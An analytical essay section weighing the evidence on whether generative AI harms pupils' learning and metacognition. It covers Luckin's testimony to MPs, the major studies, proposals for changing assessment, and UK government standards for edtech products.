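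Experiments on people at work often measure something other than their skill. In spring 2025, Alp Sungu, one of the researchers behind the Turkish maths trial, followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at a chain of Turkish private schools for *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*. He told FutureEd's *From the Field* that teachers may be letting AI produce homework and lesson plans with very little input of their own, and that the results aren't good enough. His complaint is about the lessons, and the teachers might still plan perfectly well without AI.

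The term "cognitive debt" adds to the confusion. The software researcher Storey uses it to mean a team's gradual loss of shared understanding of its own program, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). A team can lose track of code that AI wrote without any of its programmers getting worse at programming.

### Judging one's own performance

Metacognition is central to Luckin's argument, and two experiments are directly relevant to it. In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, published in 2025, Yizhou Fan and colleagues had 117 university students write and revise an essay. Each student had help from ChatGPT, a human expert or writing-analysis tools, or had no extra help. The ChatGPT group improved their essays the most, but they did not learn significantly more about the topic or apply what they had learned any better to a new one.

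Fan and colleagues also logged what the students did on screen, and found that the groups differed in how often and in what order they planned, checked and revised. The researchers call leaving that regulation to the AI "metacognitive laziness". They observed students during only one assignment and did not follow them afterwards, so the study can't show that this is a settled habit, as the name suggests. The ChatGPT group also did not learn significantly less than the others, so the study is better evidence that students can produce a good essay without learning more than usual than that AI does harm.

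The second experiment, on overconfidence, is reported in *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (2026). Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population who had taken the test without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. A second study with 452 people found the same pattern. The first results had circulated since 2024, so they too concern an older model.

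People who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately. This suggests that teaching people about AI may not be enough to keep them alert.

Fernandes and colleagues measured how well people judged work they had done with AI. They didn't test whether the same people had become worse at judging their unaided work, which is what Luckin fears. The Turkish trial comes a little closer, because its pupils judged their performance on a test they had taken alone. GPT Tutor didn't harm pupils' learning, but it made them overestimate it. They thought they had done significantly better on the test than the control group did, although their results were no better.

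*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes a mentoring scheme for disadvantaged students in which the AI could not supply answers and instead prompted them to reflect and choose strategies. It concludes that AI under these rules can help students regulate their learning, but calls for longer follow-up. The AI was one part of the scheme, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from the AI.

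### The older evidence on search engines and satnavs

Luckin relied on research about earlier technology before she had studies of chatbots to cite. The "Google effect" comes from four experiments that Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published in 2011 as *Google Effects on Memory*. In one, people typed trivia into a computer. Those who thought the computer would erase the facts remembered more of them than those who thought it would save them.

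In another experiment, people were slower to name the colour of computer-related words after hard quiz questions, suggesting that the questions had made them think of computers. In 2018, Colin Camerer and colleagues reported that they had tried to repeat 21 social science experiments from the journals Nature and Science. This was one of the eight whose results they could not reproduce.

The saving effect has held up better. Schooler and Storm found in 2021 that people remembered saved facts less well, provided they had reason to trust the computer to save them. But people forgot only particular facts that they expected to find again. As Gilbert's distinction between information and ability implies, that doesn't make anyone worse at memorising.

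The research on satnavs is more useful to Luckin. Toru Ishikawa and colleagues reported in 2008 that people who walked a route using GPS afterwards drew poorer maps of it than people who had first been shown the way by a guide. That is a loss of learning from one task, much like the maths result. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot looked for a lasting decline in a 2020 study of 50 drivers. Those who had used GPS more over their lifetime had worse spatial memory when they had to navigate without it. The researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and those who had used GPS most in the meantime had declined the most.

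The GPS study comes closer to showing a lasting loss of ability than any of Luckin's three chatbot studies. But it had only thirteen participants, who chose for themselves how much to use GPS. Some may have relied on it because their navigation was already getting worse.

### Reviews and longer-term evidence

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 818 papers in a Stanford University collection on AI in schools as of October 2025. Only 20 gave strong evidence of cause and effect. Fourteen of those studied students using AI, split evenly between high schools and universities, and none took place in an American school.

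AI generally improved students' work while they were using it, but results were mixed when they had to work without it. Tools that guide students step by step looked more promising than general chatbots, which is consistent with the Turkish trial. Fesler and colleagues warn that much of the research measures short-term outcomes under artificial conditions, such as a single 20-minute experiment.

Research so far gives little sign that newer models affect learning differently. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many studies, found no significant difference between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, perhaps because the tasks rarely needed the better model. It also found no significant difference between shorter and longer interventions. Neither result proves that there is no difference, and the gap between GPT-4 and the models of late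 2026 is much larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

To show that people lose abilities, researchers would need to test them before they start relying on AI and again, without it, months later. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use, cites an analysis that does at least cover ten years, with 3.2 million interactions with adaptive tutoring software. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could easily do for them, and they did worse on later questions answered under supervision, an effect that lasted.

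This evidence comes from ordinary studying followed by supervised tests, so it is harder to dismiss than a 20-minute experiment. But it does not come from a trial, and the pandemic also disrupted schooling during those ten years. The drop in study time suggests that many students never learned the material properly, rather than learning it and then losing it.

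## Luckin's proposals and the replies to them

Luckin wants schools to teach pupils how AI works and how they themselves learn, to assess what pupils can explain, and to choose AI tools that leave teachers in charge. Few people have answered these proposals directly. Daisy Christodoulou challenged her over basic skills and exams in 2023, but most other critics and allies discuss AI in schools in general.

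Three other people testified beside Luckin on 7 July 2026, at the first session of the House of Commons Education Committee's *The use of Artificial Intelligence and EdTech in Education* (2026). Even they mostly answered the MPs' questions rather than replying to Luckin, though they sometimes picked up one of her points. David Monis-Weston leads work on AI and edtech at Purposeful Ventures, a non-profit. John Roberts runs Oak National Academy, a public body that gives teachers free lesson materials. Neil Selwyn, a professor at Monash University in Melbourne, has studied technology in education since 1995.

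### Teaching pupils about AI and about learning

In her July 2026 slides, Luckin explains a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, by comparing it to baking a Victoria sponge. The ingredients are the user's words or data, the baking is the processing, and the cake is the answer. To recognise a cat in a photo, the program picks out colours and edges, combines them into ears and whiskers, and gives its answer. Pupils can learn this without logging in to anything, and it stays true when a company changes its chatbot.

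Luckin prefers such principles to training in particular products because, as she told the MPs, nobody can predict what pupils will need to know in three or ten years. They will certainly need to be good at learning, so she puts more weight on learning mastery and knowledge mastery than on AI itself. For learning mastery, her slides suggest that pupils record themselves thinking aloud to find where they got stuck. In a history lesson, knowledge mastery might mean that pupils discuss what evidence could show that one cause of a war mattered more than another before they rank the causes.

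Patrick Milnes of the British Chambers of Commerce, who spoke on an earlier panel that day, also opposed lessons on how to use ChatGPT. He wanted schools to teach critical thinking and problem-solving first, and then add the tools. His agreement is notable because employers might seem the most likely people to ask for product training.

Josh Hillman of the Nuffield Foundation, which funds education research, told the MPs that AI literacy lessons cover bias, false answers and ethics but usually leave out which mental processes AI supports and which it bypasses. He thinks children need to understand this too. His point is closer to Luckin's warning than the sponge is, because a pupil can know how a program recognises a cat and still let a chatbot plan her essay.

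Amelia King, director of digital transformation at Dulwich College, suggests some exercises that would help. Her Schools Week article *'Your Brain on ChatGPT'? Not if you use it right!* is a reply to Kosmyna and colleagues, not to Luckin. King would let pupils use AI to put notes they have already made into a table, then make them explain the content in their own words. Pupils could also list the topics they find hard and ask AI for a six-week revision checklist. She is warier of pupils using AI instead of remembering things themselves, and would set some assignments that they must do from memory.

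Luckin could accept all of this. But the checklist is only useful to pupils who can tell what they don't know, and Luckin expects heavy users of AI to lose that ability.

Monis-Weston told the MPs that knowing a topic is one of the most important factors in using AI well, which is a reason to spend the time on ordinary subjects. He cited an Anthropic study in which the most effective coders were the people who knew most about the field they were coding for, not those who had learned AI skills. Pupils who rely on AI while they are still building that knowledge skip the effort they need to acquire it, so they sometimes have to avoid AI if they are to use it well later.

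Luckin conceded in the same session that "you have to learn something" to develop these thinking skills. Monis-Weston's point does little to weaken Luckin's proposals if teachers build metacognition into history or maths, as she recommends. It is a stronger objection to teaching AI literacy as a separate subject, because lessons on neural networks would take time away from subjects such as history.

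Oak has already published digital literacy lessons, which it developed with the Raspberry Pi Foundation. Allison Gardner, one of the MPs, asked Roberts whether the lessons would help children's cognitive development. He replied that they should help pupils use technology in ways that support their education, but he offered no evidence that the lessons do this.

### One essay, assessed three ways

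Luckin's slides propose three changes to assessment: "show the work", "stage the work" and "speak the work". Each shifts attention from what students hand in to how they produced it and whether they understand it.

To show her work, the pupil hands in her prompts with the essay and explains why she kept or changed the chatbot's order of causes. Writing the explanation makes her think about the order at least once, unless she asks the chatbot to write it. She could also delete embarrassing prompts before she hands in the rest.

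The teacher stages the work by spreading the essay over three weeks. The pupil writes a plan in class without AI, brings in a draft a week later, and then hands in the final version with a note on what she changed. The plan shows the teacher what the pupil could do alone. If she did every stage at home, though, a chatbot could produce a believable plan and a believably rough draft.

To speak the work, the student spends five minutes answering questions, such as why the alliances come before the crisis in the Balkans and what would change her mind. Luckin writes on her slide that AI "cannot stand in for understanding" here, and this is the hardest of the three to fake. But five minutes each for a class of thirty takes two and a half hours. Luckin also told the MPs that people will largely use AI through glasses or by voice. If she is right, teachers will have to supervise a spoken assessment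 as carefully as an exam.

A cheaper combination might be to supervise only the plan and question a few pupils at random.

Luckin also told the MPs that teachers should expect more from students who may use AI. The history pupil might have to defend her order of causes against a historian who disagrees. Raising the standard helps if the teacher tests her understanding, but a better chatbot can meet it for her if the teacher marks only the finished essay.

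Luckin's evidence for changing assessment is the Wonkhe survey, which she overstated to the MPs. She said that 47% of students doubted their grades because they had used AI to produce the work. On her own slide, 47% is only the share who worry that their grades don't reflect what they know, and people had that worry long before chatbots.

None of her three changes relies on AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. The case against detectors follows from her remark that generative AI exposed, but did not create, the gap between handing work in and understanding it. Even a perfect detector would leave that gap in place. The history teacher could use it to confirm that the pupil had written every sentence herself, but not to find out whether she had borrowed the plan or could explain it.

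Another option, proposed in Schools Week's *Pupils using AI to do coursework are cheating themselves* (2026), is to warn pupils that they risk swapping "a short-term grade for a longer-term gap". The warning is fair, but a pupil who needs the grade soon may well take that risk.

The committee ran out of time before it reached assessment, so the other witnesses did not comment on it.

### AI in the background

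In Luckin's version of human-centred design, the pupil often does not use the AI at all. She told the MPs that an AI tutor can support a teaching assistant, who then has richer conversations with the child. According to her slides, a tool of this kind at Stretford High School freed assistants to work with more pupils and helped one boy who needed constant reassurance about his marks. But some pupils depended on a person's tone of voice and facial expression to feel safe, and pupils who used the tool themselves risked missing what the teacher was telling the whole class.

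Where students do use AI directly, she wants it to prompt them to plan, monitor and reflect, and to show them their progress. She also sets limits by age:

| Age | Luckin's advice |
|---|---|
| 3 to 6 | AI isn't needed; talk, play and read aloud |
| 7 to 11 | Show children AI and talk about it, but don't hand it over |
| 12 to 14 | Supervised use where the tool's age rules allow it |
| 15 to 18 | More of a partnership, with open discussion of what students hand over and why, and protected time for unaided thinking |

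Monis-Weston's account of calculators suggests that age is only part of the answer. He said that calculators do little harm before children start learning the relevant arithmetic, get in the way while they learn it, at around years four and five, and prevent wasted effort afterwards. By that logic, a sixteen-year-old starting Spanish may need as much protection in Spanish as a younger child does in maths. He also pointed out that children have always asked parents and friends for help when stuck. Some have nobody to ask, and AI could be useful to them.

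Even if teachers stay in charge, they too might hand over their thinking to AI. Monis-Weston worries about shortcuts in planning and marking, because teachers use both to work out what to do in the next lesson. Roberts agreed that planning matters more than the plan, and said that Oak had designed its AI lesson assistant, Aila, to involve teachers in the process.

Roberts told the MPs that Aila saved its users about three hours a week, according to Oak's own evidence, and that an independent trial was under way. The Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers' lesson planning time by a quarter* reported the results in October 2026. In a randomised trial of 464 teachers in 108 schools, teachers with Aila spent two and a half hours a week on planning, 49 minutes less than the comparison group's three hours and 19 minutes. A three-hour saving would have left the comparison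 group with only 19 minutes of planning a week. Use of Aila also fell during the ten weeks, and fewer than one in five teachers felt that it had meaningfully influenced their work.

In *AI needs to fit around how teachers work* (2026), published in Schools Week that month, Roberts argues that the question is now where generative AI really helps teachers, not simply what it can do. He was writing about Oak's experience, not answering Luckin. She had told the MPs that workload was the wrong question and that AI should help teachers do things they couldn't do before. The trial didn't set out to measure whether AI did this.

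Selwyn doubts that the technology stays in the background. In American classrooms where pupils spend an hour or two a day with an AI tutor, he said, teachers keep it running and make up for the information it lacks about each child, much like the staff at supermarket self-checkouts. His project in Australia has found that most teachers are not using AI tools in the clever ways a vocal minority describe. The teachers he speaks to worry less about themselves than about new colleagues who will never have planned lessons without AI.

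### The Caterham Prep pilot

Luckin's slides also describe a pilot at Caterham Prep, a fee-paying school, where the deputy head, Lex Lang, led three successive studies of a custom AI tool. The tool gave pupils feedback during lessons, and the school hoped it would make them more independent.

Among pupils, the most frequent users of the tool reported the strongest gains in independence and control over their learning. Pupils who embraced the school's new learning framework also got better at deciding what kind of help they needed. But the second study found "virtually no measurable impact". Most teachers and pupils stopped using the tool once the lead researcher was no longer championing it and micromanaging its use. Technical faults permanently put some older pupils off using it, and children in years three and four (ages seven to nine) needed a lot of adult help. Luckin advises schools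 to show AI to pupils of that age rather than hand it over.

A pilot like this can show whether a tool is practical and why people give up on it, but not that the tool made anyone more independent. The keenest users may have been more independent to start with, or more inclined to give encouraging answers. Monis-Weston told the MPs about the same problem in early studies of AI tutors, many of which got good results by counting only the children who used the tool properly. The gains at Caterham were also self-reported, and the Turkish pupils with the hint-giving tutor thought they had learned more than they had.

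The team concluded that implementation and school culture mattered more than the tool alone. This is plausible, since an unused tool can't help anyone. But it makes it hard to show that the tool doesn't work, because anyone can blame a failure on poor implementation. The team would need to show that the tool works when an ordinary teacher uses it without the deputy head's constant attention.

Selwyn thinks that such research can never settle the matter for a whole school system. He told the MPs that researchers have tried for decades to prove that technology improves or harms learning, and that every lesson has too many variables. He called the current rush to prove that generative AI boosts learning "pseudoscientific at best". Luckin, by contrast, said that researchers have the tools to find out, and should develop quicker ways of producing evidence while the technology keeps changing.

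Selwyn is right that results from one school may not hold in another, but he goes too far if he means that we can learn nothing about causes from experiments. The Turkish maths trial is a good reason for schools to choose a tool that gives hints over one that gives answers, even if the trial can't be used to predict a country's exam results.

### What the government expects of AI products

Tom Richmond, a former adviser to the Department for Education, wanted ministers to act on the same worry. Tes' *AI risks harming pupils' ability to learn, research finds* (2025) describes his paper for the Social Market Foundation, a think tank. In it he warned of a "cognitive collapse", meaning that standards would fall because pupils and teachers no longer thought as hard about their tasks. He thought younger and lower-attaining pupils were the most vulnerable.

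Schools can carry out most of Luckin's remedies themselves, whereas Richmond urged the government to review its guidance, which he said gave too little weight to learning. His evidence doesn't justify the word "collapse". He cited a study of 666 people in which frequent AI users scored lower on critical thinking, but weaker thinkers may use AI more. He also cited the "metacognitive laziness" experiment, which can't show a lasting decline either. The department replied that its guidance already advised caution with AI tools for pupils.

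Four months later, the department added a section on cognitive development to its product safety standards. The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, in the version of 19 January 2026, tells suppliers to make every effort to prevent "cognitive deskilling". It expects products for learners to:

- give hints or partial steps first, and no full answers by default
- ask learners to attempt a step or explain what they understand before helping them
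- show a full solution only after a genuine attempt
- detect when learners ask the system to do the work for them, for example by pasting in an answer or clicking "complete this for me"
- report to teachers how often this happens

If the history pupil asked such a product for an essay plan, it should first prompt her to suggest a cause. The rules closely resemble the design of Bastani's hint-giving tool, so products that follow them may, like that tool, prevent harm to learning without improving it. Withholding complete worked examples by default could even hinder learning, since research on cognitive load has found that beginners often learn well from studying them.

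The standards also leave a gap for essays. They allow research and writing aids to give full solutions more readily than tutoring tools, and the only safeguard on switching between the two is some friction or a teacher's approval. A pupil can also get past the attempt rule by typing any plausible guess, unless the software can tell a guess from a real attempt.

The Education Secretary said in a January speech that the standards "prevent AI acting as a substitute for cognitive development" (Department for Education, *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*). That claim was too strong, because the standards are guidance, aimed mainly at companies that supply schools. In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Davies (2026) suspected that many tools already in schools did not yet meet the standards.

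In November 2026 the government set out plans for a certification scheme. Lucas (2026) writes in *Ed tech certification scheme* that it will check whether products meet safety requirements, and that ministers may make participation compulsory if too few companies join. Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) reports that the proposals cover AI tutoring tools. Certification would give schools a safer choice of products, but it wouldn't change the general chatbots on pupils' phones.

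### Pausing AI in schools

CalMatters' *Why California teachers want a statewide pause on AI in classrooms* (2026) calls for a moratorium until teachers have been trained and the state has stronger privacy protections. Selwyn told the MPs that Norway had announced a near ban on AI for children up to 13. He understands the backlash, but fears that schools will swing "all the way back to nothing" and lose whatever benefits the technology has. Monis-Weston said that banning a technology and using it everywhere had both always proved wrong in the past.

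In *Pause AI in Schools. But Not Before You Do This First*, Renteria, chief program officer at the non-profit Common Sense Media, compares AI bans to abstinence-only sex education. Renteria argues that students will use AI regardless of the rules, so schools should teach them to handle it.

None of these people is responding to Luckin. Her position is close to the California teachers' on when to introduce AI tools and to Renteria's on teaching pupils about them.
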